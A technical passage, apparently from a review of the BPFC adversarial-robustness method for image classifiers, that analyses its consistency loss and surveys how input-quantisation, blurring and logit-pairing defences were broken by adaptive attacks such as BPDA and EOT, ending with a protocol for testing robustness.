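Addepalli and colleagues decide which epoch's network to keep by measuring accuracy on validation images attacked with I-FGSM, which repeats small FGSM steps. They do this during the last 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the last 30 on the other two datasets. BPFC therefore uses adversarial examples to select the model, but never to update the weights.

In adversarial training, the choice of epoch makes a large difference. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Picking the epoch by test accuracy leaks information about the test set into the model, but they showed that picking it with 1,000 held-out images works nearly as well. For a smaller network, this gave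 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set. Addepalli and colleagues use separate validation images to pick the epoch, so their test figures don't have this leak.

The 8-point gap does not necessarily apply to BPFC, because the network in that experiment was overfitting to attacked training images, which BPFC never uses. Addepalli and colleagues report no result for the last epoch, so it is unknown how much selection contributed to their 34.4% under PGD-1000. Selecting by attack is still common. Liu and colleagues, for example, report both the epoch with the highest PGD-20 accuracy and the last one. Other methods that train without adversarial examples also use attacks to follow progress. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) tests one such method every 20 epochs during training, using PGD-20 and both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD.

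Selecting with I-FGSM also risks choosing a network that only appears robust. If the gradients at one epoch happen to make I-FGSM ineffective, the network from that epoch scores well and may be selected. A stronger attack on the validation images would reduce this risk. To measure what BPFC achieves without attacks in training or selection, a developer would have to fix the stopping epoch in advance and report that network's robust accuracy.

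## What the consistency loss does and does not control

Addepalli and colleagues explain BPFC's robustness by arguing that a lower consistency loss means a lower local Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the logits can change near an image. For all images x′ within a chosen distance of x, it is the smallest number K that satisfies

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖₂

The left side is the change in the logits, and the last factor is the change in the image, both measured as Euclidean distances. K is therefore the largest ratio of logit change to image change for any image in the neighbourhood.

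A low K would protect against every attack within the budget. An attacker who shifts 3,072 values by up to 8 levels each moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 8 · √3,072, or about 443 levels. The logits then move by at most about 443K, and the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 times that, or about 627K. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 627K, no permitted change can alter the label.

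### From the loss to the Lipschitz constant

Addepalli and colleagues consider only networks whose cross-entropy on the training images is below some threshold. Among these, training looks for the one with the smallest average ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖₂². They divide this quantity by ‖x − q(x)‖₂², the squared distance between the image x and its coarse copy q(x), which doesn't depend on the network's weights. They reason that this squared distance has the same average for every image, so minimising the loss amounts to minimising the ratio. They then equate minimising the ratio with minimising the local Lipschitz constant.

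The distance is only roughly constant across images. With k = 5, the average squared move ranges from 0 for a pixel at a bin centre to 256 for one at a bin edge. If pixel values are evenly spread, the average is about 107, but an image with large flat areas can be far above or below that. Some images therefore count more than others, but this weakens the argument only slightly.

The last step is the weak one because the loss averages over random coarse copies, while K is a maximum over all nearby images. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the average squared ratio is a lower bound on K², and reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce K.

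The random copies also cover little of the neighbourhood around each image. Each image gets one new copy per epoch, or 100 copies over the whole of CIFAR-10 training, in a space with 3,072 dimensions. About half the pixels also move by the same amount in every copy. The network uses the same weights for all images, so what it learns from one copy can carry over to other images, and training produces 4 million copies in total. However, none of these copies is chosen to cause an error. A typical copy is about 570 levels from its original in Euclidean distance, which is further than any permitted attack can move it. BPFC therefore trains on changes that are large enough, but mostly not in the directions an attacker would choose.

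### What the loss averages

Independent random noise is easier to analyse than rounding and shows what such an average measures. The Jacobian J of a network is the table of its slopes, in which the entry J_ci says how much the logit of class c changes per unit of change in input value i. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If u is a small change to the image, then

g_c(x + u) − g_c(x) ≈ Σᵢ J_ci uᵢ

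Squaring the sum gives a term J_ci J_cj uᵢ uⱼ for every pair of inputs. Suppose each uᵢ has mean zero and variance s², independently of the others. Then the average of uᵢuⱼ is zero for two different inputs and s² when i and j are the same. Only the squares are left, and adding them up over the classes gives

E‖g(x + u) − g(x)‖₂² ≈ s² · Σ_c Σᵢ J_ci² = s² · ‖J‖_F²

The last symbol is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. An attacker relies on the terms that dropped out, which describe inputs acting together.

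*There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) derived this result for a simplified form of Laine and Aila's consistency training. The approximation is exact for a linear model, as *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) points out for image reconstruction. It fits BPFC's quantised copies less well, because their changes reach almost 24 levels and don't average to zero for a given pixel. A pixel at 100, for example, has an average coarse value of 104. The large changes do have an advantage, because a distant copy gives information about what the network does a few levels away, which the slope at one point does not.

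### Noise training and Jacobian penalties

The link between noise and slopes is older than research on adversarial examples. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that, for small noise, training on noisy inputs with the original targets has the same minimum as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the squared slopes. The noise variance sets the weight of the penalty. His expansion also contains second derivatives multiplied by the difference between output and target, but these terms vanish at the minimum to the same order of accuracy. They don't arise in the leading term of the consistency loss, because that loss contains no target.

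Training on noisy images alone adds very little adversarial robustness, even if it penalises slopes as consistency training does. *PRBench* (2025) reports a ResNet-18 trained with uniform noise that scored 97.9% on a measure of robustness to uniform noise of 0.03, or about 8 levels, but had 0.01% robust accuracy under PGD with 10 steps. In the ablation by Addepalli and colleagues, a consistency loss on copies with noise of the same strength gave 31.9% robust accuracy under PGD-1000.

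Bishop's formula may explain why. For cross-entropy and an output y between 0 and 1, he found a penalty proportional to the squared slope of y divided by y(1 − y). In terms of the logit, the penalty is proportional to the squared slope of the logit multiplied by y(1 − y), which is 0.25 at y = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at y = 0.99. The penalty from noise training therefore shrinks as the network becomes confident. BPFC compares logits directly, so its penalty doesn't shrink in this way, and λ multiplies it by up to 729. This explanation is likely but untested, because the two networks came from different experiments.

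A developer can also penalise the Jacobian itself. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated its squared Frobenius norm from random combinations of the outputs. Training took about 1.3 times as long on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while clean accuracy hardly changed (98.9% and 99.0%), and the network withstood both random noise and PGD better. It also outperformed an adversarially trained network, but that network had trained only on FGSM examples with budgets up to 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each value by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied such a penalty after ordinary training and reported high robustness to FGSM and two other attacks of the time, none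 of which was PGD. Both results support the idea that smaller slopes help, but neither shows that they can replace adversarial training.

### A linear model with 3,072 equal weights

A linear model shows how far apart the average and worst cases can be. Suppose its score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each with weight 1. The Euclidean norm of the weights is √3,072, or about 55.4.

Uniform noise between −8 and 8 has a standard deviation of 8/√3, or about 4.6 levels. It typically moves the score by about 256, which is 4.6 times the norm of the weights. The worst permitted change raises every value by 8 and moves the score by 8 · 3,072 = 24,576, which is 96 times as much. A factor of √3 comes from the noise usually being smaller than the limit. The other factor, √3,072, comes from the worst change moving the score in the same direction at every value, while random changes partly cancel.

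If the label flips once the score falls by 2,000, random noise would have to change the score by almost eight standard deviations to flip it, which practically never happens, but an attacker would need to lower each value by only 0.65 of a level. A consistency loss based on noisy copies of this image would be tiny compared with the squared change in the score an attacker can cause.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar relation for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. With d inputs, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. This estimate matched the deep networks they tested. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also found that, in a linear example with 2,500 inputs, robustness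 to random uniform noise was at least 15 times robustness to adversarial changes.

More recent work confirms that the number of input values matters in practice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions. To fool an adversarially trained EfficientNet on 90% of the vegetable seed photographs it had classified correctly, they needed a mean squared change per value of 0.000667 at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 0.0000219 at 400 × 400. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes this drop.

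### Why a lower average helps and when it does not

If training halves every weight in the linear model while the score needed to flip the label stays the same, the typical change and the worst change both halve, so lowering the average helps. The worst change to a linear score is at most 8 · √3,072 times the norm of the weights, so a smaller norm lowers that limit. For the whole Jacobian, Hoffman and colleagues note that the sum of the absolute slopes is at most √(IC) times the Frobenius norm, where I is the number of inputs and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 175, which is so large that a network can reduce its average sensitivity a great deal and still be easy to fool.

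The average can even fall without any improvement in the worst case. Suppose two models measure the brightness of a uniformly grey picture, in which every pixel value carries the same information. One model uses a single value and the other averages all 3,072.

| | Reads one value (weight 1) | Averages all values (weight 1/3,072 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Response when the whole picture brightens by 1 level | 1 | 1 |
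| Typical change under uniform noise of up to 8 levels | 4.6 | 0.083 |
| Average squared change | 21.3 | 0.0069 |
| Worst change at a budget of 8 levels | 8 | 8 |

Both models do the task equally well, and an attacker can move either score by 8. A consistency loss with independent noise measures the average squared change in the score, which is 3,072 times smaller for the second model. Training with this loss would therefore favour averaging over many pixels, which cancels independent noise but does not protect against an attacker who moves all the pixels together.

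The worst change depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both columns. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, extend this to deep networks. They show that a loss with a penalty on the absolute slopes is an approximate upper bound on the loss under an attacker who can change each input value by a limited amount. A Euclidean penalty gives the corresponding bound for an attacker who can move the input a limited Euclidean distance.

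BPFC's penalty uses Euclidean distance, so one would expect it to do relatively better against Euclidean attacks. Addepalli and colleagues have some evidence of this on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change that alters a label, needed an average change of 0.804 against BPFC and 0.697 against their adversarially trained network. Yet the adversarially trained network is more robust to PGD that limits the change to each input value. On MNIST the two were practically equal, and on Fashion-MNIST the adversarially trained network did better, so the pattern is not general.

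### Random noise and PGD on the same network

Addepalli and colleagues also tested a trained BPFC network on images with random noise. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 100 from each class, and made 100,000 noisy versions of each by shifting every pixel value independently and uniformly at random within the budget of 8/255. The network classified 79.76% of these versions correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 82.4% on the full test set. Its accuracy under PGD-1000 with the same budget was 34.4%.

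The noise figure is an average over about 100 million noisy images, while an image counts as lost to an attack if the attack finds a single harmful version. The choice of 1,000 images also makes the noise figure uncertain by about 1.3 points. Neither of these comes close to explaining the 45-point gap. For nearly half the test images, almost every random change within the budget is harmless, but PGD finds a harmful one.

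Drawing more samples would not close the gap. In the linear model, the largest of 100,000 random changes would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations, less than 5% of the worst permitted change. According to *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), the number of random changes needed to find such weaknesses may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

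Athiwaratkun and colleagues found something similar when they changed a network's weights instead of its inputs. Consistency training made the error less sensitive to weight changes along the path that training had taken, but not along the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They suspected this was because they drew the training perturbations at random from a fixed set instead of choosing them to increase the loss.

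### Correlated quantisation error

The analysis so far assumes independent noise, but rounding tends to move neighbouring pixels together, which Addepalli and colleagues see as an advantage.

For a linear score with weights w, the average squared change under any random error e is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ E[eᵢeⱼ]

When errors are correlated, the terms for pairs of inputs no longer vanish. Suppose the 16 values in each 4 × 4 patch of one colour channel always change by the same amount. In the model with equal weights, the typical change is then four times as large as with independent errors of the same size. The ratio of the worst change to the typical change falls from 96 to 24, so the loss penalises much more of what an attacker could do.

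If half the weights in each patch are +1 and half are −1, an error shared across the patch cancels out, and the average change in the score is zero. An attacker can still move the score by 24,576 by raising some values and lowering others. For a given total error, correlating the errors makes the loss constrain some directions more and others less. Errors shared across a patch cover smooth changes in brightness well but fine checkered patterns badly, so they help only if the harmful directions are mostly smooth.

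Partial coverage may also protect less than it appears to. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can change the input in only a randomly chosen 1% of its dimensions. Against a linear classifier, this attacker needs a change about 10 times as long as the shortest harmful one. Making such a classifier completely insensitive in a random 99% of the dimensions would therefore make the shortest harmful change about 10 times as long.

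Addepalli and colleagues do not measure how closely rounding errors resemble the perturbations that fool their networks, and their ablation gave the idea little support. A direct test would first compare how much an ordinary network's logits change under rounding errors and under independent noise of equal Euclidean length. It would then measure how much of a typical PGD perturbation lies in the directions in which rounding errors tend to lie.

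## Why defences that quantise or blur the input at prediction time have failed

BPFC quantises images only during training, and the finished network classifies the unquantised image. Other defences quantise every image just before the network classifies it. This works with a network that is already trained, and it seems a more direct way to remove an attack because small changes mostly affect the low bits. Researchers have proposed several such defences since 2017, and related ones that blur the image or add noise to it. They reported high robust accuracy, but most of it disappeared once someone designed an attack for the specific defence.

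### How rounding blocks a gradient attack

The defended classifier computes f(T(x)), where T is the rounding step and f is the network. With bins 32 levels wide and no noise, T turns pixels at 99, 100 and 101 all into 112. The slope of T is therefore zero everywhere except at the bin edges, where T jumps and has no slope. The attacker's gradient is the slope of T multiplied by the gradient at the rounded image, so it is zero as well. FGSM and PGD move each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so they leave the image unchanged. A successful attack may still exist, because lowering the pixel from 100 to 95 stays within a budget of 8 levels and changes its rounded value from 112 to 80.

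*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker rounds the image and runs the network exactly as the defender would, then computes the gradient with respect to the rounded image. The attacker applies that gradient to the original image as if rounding had a slope of 1:

∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at T(x)

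The approximation is reasonable because T(x) is close to x. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples. The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. When the attackers used a smooth substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

If the approximate gradient points towards darkening a pixel whose value is 100, PGD keeps lowering that value, but the coarse value doesn't change until the pixel drops below the bin edge at 96. Pixels too far from an edge never cross one, but by the earlier calculation for evenly spread values, the larger jumps in pixels that do cross make up for this on average.

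*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven of them depended on unusable gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

### Bit-depth reduction and feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed two simple ways to remove detail from an image before classification: reducing its colour depth and smoothing it. It hypothesised that common image formats record more detail than a classifier needs, so removing some should give an attacker fewer opportunities and hardly affect accuracy. It also used these transformations to detect adversarial inputs.

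*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested colour-depth reduction, at depths from 1 to 7 bits, against an attacker who takes the defence into account. The strongest setting reduced MNIST digits to pure black and white. The attack still succeeded on every image, although the average Euclidean change rose from 1.38 without the defence to 3.86 with it. This almost threefold increase is a real gain on MNIST, but the defence did not stop an attacker who was free to make larger changes.

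Reducing bit depth has also failed on large photographs. Guo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet as a baseline, along with cropping, JPEG compression and two more elaborate ways of reconstructing an image. Their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, on the backward pass treating each as if it left the image unchanged. It also used suitable attacks on the other transformations, and accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

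Quantising inside the network has not done better. EMPIR, a defence from 2020, takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their weights and intermediate values in only 2 or 4 bits. In its original evaluation, EMPIR had 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, about 25 levels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked this average with 100 steps of PGD, cutting accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 8 levels.

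### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, one per threshold. With l thresholds and a brightness x between 0 and 1, bit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten thresholds, a pixel at 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This discards the same information as rounding to a fixed set of values, but the network receives ten inputs for the pixel instead of one and can give each its own weight. Buckman and colleagues proposed the encoding in 2018 to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

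Ordinary gradient steps don't work on strings of bits, so Buckman and colleagues developed an attack that searches over the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to about 8 levels, the encoding alone gave 50% robust accuracy under this attack, and adding adversarial training raised it to 80%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that, in Buckman and colleagues' own results, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the 80% model's accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows the whole model can use those examples too, so the attack that left 80% was not the strongest available.

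For the re-test, the attackers kept the real bits on the forward pass and replaced each one on the backward pass with a ramp that is zero up to its threshold and rises steadily beyond it. Accuracy with thermometer encoding alone fell to 1% for perturbations of about 4 levels and to 0% for 8. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

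### Why discretisation works on MNIST and fails on photographs

Chen and colleagues tested whether these defences would work if the permitted values were chosen better. They attacked rounded images with a form of BPDA that replaces the rounding function with a smooth curve on the backward pass. The curve is a weighted average of all the permitted values, with most weight on those closest to the pixel's value. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for networks that had no adversarial training. For the rounded versions, they retrained the network on rounded images.

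| Dataset | Budget in levels | No rounding | Two values | Eight values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 0.0 | 80.9 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4.2 | 46.4 | 28.1 |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 7.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 |

On MNIST, rounding does work against this attacker. A black pixel has to move halfway to white before it rounds differently, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on the brightness scale. This is consistent with the successful attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, which had no per-pixel limit. A Euclidean change of 3.86 on the same scale is enough to move about 60 black pixels halfway to white.

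The CIFAR-10 figures are much weaker than they look because the perturbation budget is only 2 levels, a quarter of the usual 8. Using two values also sharply reduces clean accuracy, to 80.4%. At a budget of 8 levels, Chen and colleagues tested only an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Rounding its inputs to eight values without retraining raised its robust accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8%.

Their explanation starts from an idealised image in which every pixel belongs to one of a few true colours. Any two of these colours are at least a distance Γ apart, and natural variation moves a pixel by at most Γ/8 from its own colour. The defender estimates the colours from training data, with an error ν smaller than Γ/16. Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν then can't make any pixel round to the wrong colour. The distances, in sixteenths of Γ, show why:

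- natural variation: at most 2
- the attack: less than 5
- the error in the estimated colour: less than 1

They add up to less than 8 sixteenths, or half the gap, so every pixel is still closest to its own colour. The network only has to tolerate the small error ν in the colours, and rounding has made it resistant to changes five times as large.

MNIST comes close to this ideal because nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white. In a typical digit, an attacker could push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across the boundary. When so few pixels can cross, a defender can list every rounded image that an attack could produce. If the network classifies them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. At a budget of 0.1, Chen and colleagues proved robustness in this way for 96.4% of the MNIST test images. At 0.3, they could prove it for only 4.3%, mostly because there were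 too many combinations to check.

By contrast, the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clearly separate clusters among them. With a palette of 300 colours, an attacker could turn a typical image into about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded versions. Choosing the palette to fit the data didn't help much. At a budget of 2 levels, 300 colours chosen by frequency gave 20.5% robust accuracy after retraining, and 300 chosen by clustering gave 17.1%.

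Changing the number of colours can't solve the problem, because using too few merges different classes and using too many lets an attacker change one colour into another. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for an ordinarily trained network, because small regions with different labels lie close together around most images. Rounding is therefore unlikely to protect such a network on complex images. Any robustness BPFC has on photographs must come from what the network learns during training, since the rounding itself provides little.

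### A recent filter modelled on the retina

Blurring an image can hide gradients in the same way. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, placed a filter modelled on the retina in front of three standard networks. Each pixel drives a simulated light-sensitive cell, electrical connections between neighbouring cells smooth the image, and the cells' peak voltages become the network's input. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the three networks kept 43.6% to 68.4% accuracy under PGD, while networks using JPEG compression or reduced bit depth fell to about 10%. Training on images with random black and white specks raised the filtered networks' accuracy to between 69.1% and 85.0%.

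Two results suggest gradient masking, meaning that the filter had made adversarial examples harder to find without moving them further away from the original images. First, after training with specks, two of the three networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. For the ResNet-50, accuracy was 83.1% under PGD and 75.7% under FGSM. PGD takes many small steps, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM, which takes one large step. Second, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change took more than ten times as many steps as it did against other defences, yet the change it found was not the largest among them.

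Yue and colleagues confirmed the suspicion themselves by rewriting the filter as a 600-layer network that gradients can pass through. Both FGSM and PGD then succeeded. They suspect that the filter's nonlinear operations mask the true gradient. In their view, the filter may still explain human robustness, because the brain sends no signals back from the cortex to the retina. That does not protect a computer model, because an attacker can compute gradients on a copy of it.

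### Ensemble everything everywhere

The closest recent parallel to BPFC is the classifier in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which also trains on several versions of an image, including coarse ones, and doesn't need adversarial training. For a CIFAR-10 image, it makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to 32 and stacks them into a single input with 12 colour channels. It also adds random noise before and after the enlargement, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. The idea came from the small, constant movements of human eyes. Unlike BPFC, the classifier repeats these steps for every prediction.

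The defence also takes predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly resemble a dog. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score for that class across the layers. The final score for a class is its median across the layers, or another fixed rank such as the third highest.

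The following logits for an image of a frog are invented. An attack has fooled only layer C, but very strongly.

| | Frog | Truck | Frog after subtraction | Truck after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer B | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer C | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain average | 2 | 3.3 | | |
| Median (CrossMax) | | | 0 | −2 |

A plain average gives "truck" because of layer C, while CrossMax gives "frog". But CrossMax hides information from a gradient attack. The truck score of −2 comes from layer A alone, so the attack can't use its gradient to work out how to change layer B. The frog score is a layer's highest logit minus itself, so it is always zero and has no gradient. A small change to the image can also switch which layer determines the score.

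Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on their model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of robustness because it suggested that the gradients pointed towards meaningful changes to the image.

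*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (revised February 2025) reported a very different figure. The evaluators trained the defence with its official code, since the larger models behind the 72% were not public, and measured 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. They also replaced the final layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to measure robustness.

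Part of the problem was the randomness. Each prediction uses new noise and shifts, so a single gradient describes one random version of the classifier and may be a poor guide to the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

If the draws are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of 10. The same technique, EOT, had already defeated a defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, cutting its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the defence's developers had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible.

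The evaluators replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the full defence. In the table, each row from PGD to the second-to-last adds one change to the attack. All figures are accuracy in per cent at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
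| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| CrossMax replaced during the search | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted AutoAttack PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, more than 21 points. If CrossMax had been making the network robust, examples found without it should have failed against the full defence. Most of the extra examples still fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly been making them harder for attacks to find. The evaluators used only 100 test images, so the final figure is uncertain by about 3 points, far too little to explain the fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. The recognisable changes that attacks produce are weak evidence of robustness, since attacks on an easily fooled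 model can produce them too.

The evaluators' first attack was also wrong. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget of 8/255 from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel could have moved by ten times the permitted amount, and an attack that exceeds its budget can make even a sound defence look broken. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, the evaluators saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data. Anyone attacking BPFC can do the same and compare each attacked image with its original to check that the attack stayed within its budget.

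### Logit pairing and its re-tests

Logit pairing is closer to BPFC mathematically than any of these defences, and the finished network contains no rounding, filter or randomness. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* proposed two versions. The clean version, the penalty on unmodified images mentioned earlier, often compares images from different classes, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. It adds little computation, and the original tests found it almost as good as adversarial training on two datasets when the attacker had no access to the model. The adversarial version compares an image with its own adversarial example x + δ*. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write its loss as

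L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(g(x), g(x + δ*))

where D measures the distance between two lists of logits. Replacing x + δ* with the quantised copy q(x), and using the squared Euclidean distance for D, gives BPFC's loss.

On ImageNet, the adversarial version had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% against attacks that aim for a particular wrong label with a budget of 16 levels. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly, and that using up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. Plots of the loss showed that training had sometimes created a bumpy surface with a dip close to the image, so the attack took longer but still succeeded. The defence's developers acknowledged the result but said their figure came from other, unreleased models.

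Mosbach and colleagues re-tested several versions on MNIST at a budget of 76.5 levels. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Logit squeezing" penalises the size of the logits, and SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

| Training method | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 random starts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
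| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lost almost all their robustness once the attack used larger steps and many starting points. On CIFAR-10 at 16 levels, the strongest attack reduced their accuracy to 0.0% and 1.7% respectively. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients, didn't reveal the problem, so one good result under such an attack is not enough to rule out gradient masking.

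Adversarial logit pairing did much better in these tests, even though its classification loss, like BPFC's, used only clean images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. A loss that pairs logits can produce some robustness, though Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that a distorted loss surface accounts for part of its lead over adversarial training. Which image is paired with the clean one seems to matter a great deal. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that the ImageNet version suffered from training on examples aimed at a particular wrong label, which are not the worst examples for the network. BPFC's random copies are even further from the worst case.

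### Which of these problems BPFC avoids

BPFC's finished network has no rounding step, no random input and no special rule for combining predictions. One backward pass gives its exact gradient at the attacker's image, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA or EOT. Putting the quantiser back at prediction time would lose this advantage. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it would also add little real robustness, though it may be tempting because the network has learned to give nearly the same output for the coarse copy. Including BPFC's noise step as well would make the predictions random and the defence harder to test.

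The masking that defeated logit pairing could still occur in BPFC, because it comes from the weights the network learns. BPFC has one advantage over clean logit pairing, because a network can give similar logits to a frog and its coarse copy and still classify the frog confidently. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits even for a frog and a truck, which conflicts with classifying them, and smaller logits are an easy compromise. But BPFC's consistency loss compares only an image and its copy, so it does not directly penalise bumps between them. New noise in every epoch makes such bumps harder to maintain but does not rule them out.

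BPFC loses only about one percentage point of accuracy between PGD-20 and PGD-1000, whereas adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet was exposed by a sharp drop in accuracy when the attack took more steps. Clean logit pairing collapsed fully only under larger step sizes and thousands of random starts, so a test of BPFC has to vary those settings too.

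## Testing whether the robustness is real

BPFC's 34.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from testing with one attack, PGD-1000, so the true figure is at most 34.4%. A better estimate requires running several attacks that fail for different reasons on the same trained network, and counting an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Order | Attack | Sign of a problem |
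|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD with more steps, then with smaller and larger ones | Accuracy keeps falling |
| 2 | PGD from many random starting points | Accuracy ends well below that of a single run |
| 3 | PGD on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival | Accuracy drops clearly below the cross-entropy result |
| 4 | AutoAttack | Accuracy drops by much more than a few points |
| 5 | Attacks that use no gradients | They fool the network on images that survived the gradient attacks |
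| 6 | An attack designed for BPFC | Accuracy drops below every earlier result |
| 7 | An attack with so large a budget that it must succeed | Accuracy stays above chance |

If the last check fails, the attack is faulty and the earlier results mean little, so it is worth running this check quickly at the start too. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

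### More steps and other step sizes

PGD with too few steps can stop long before it reaches an adversarial example. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists results for JARN, a method that trains a network's gradients to resemble the image. JARN kept 50.0% accuracy under PGD with 5 steps, 27.6% with 10 and 15.5% with 20. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.26%.

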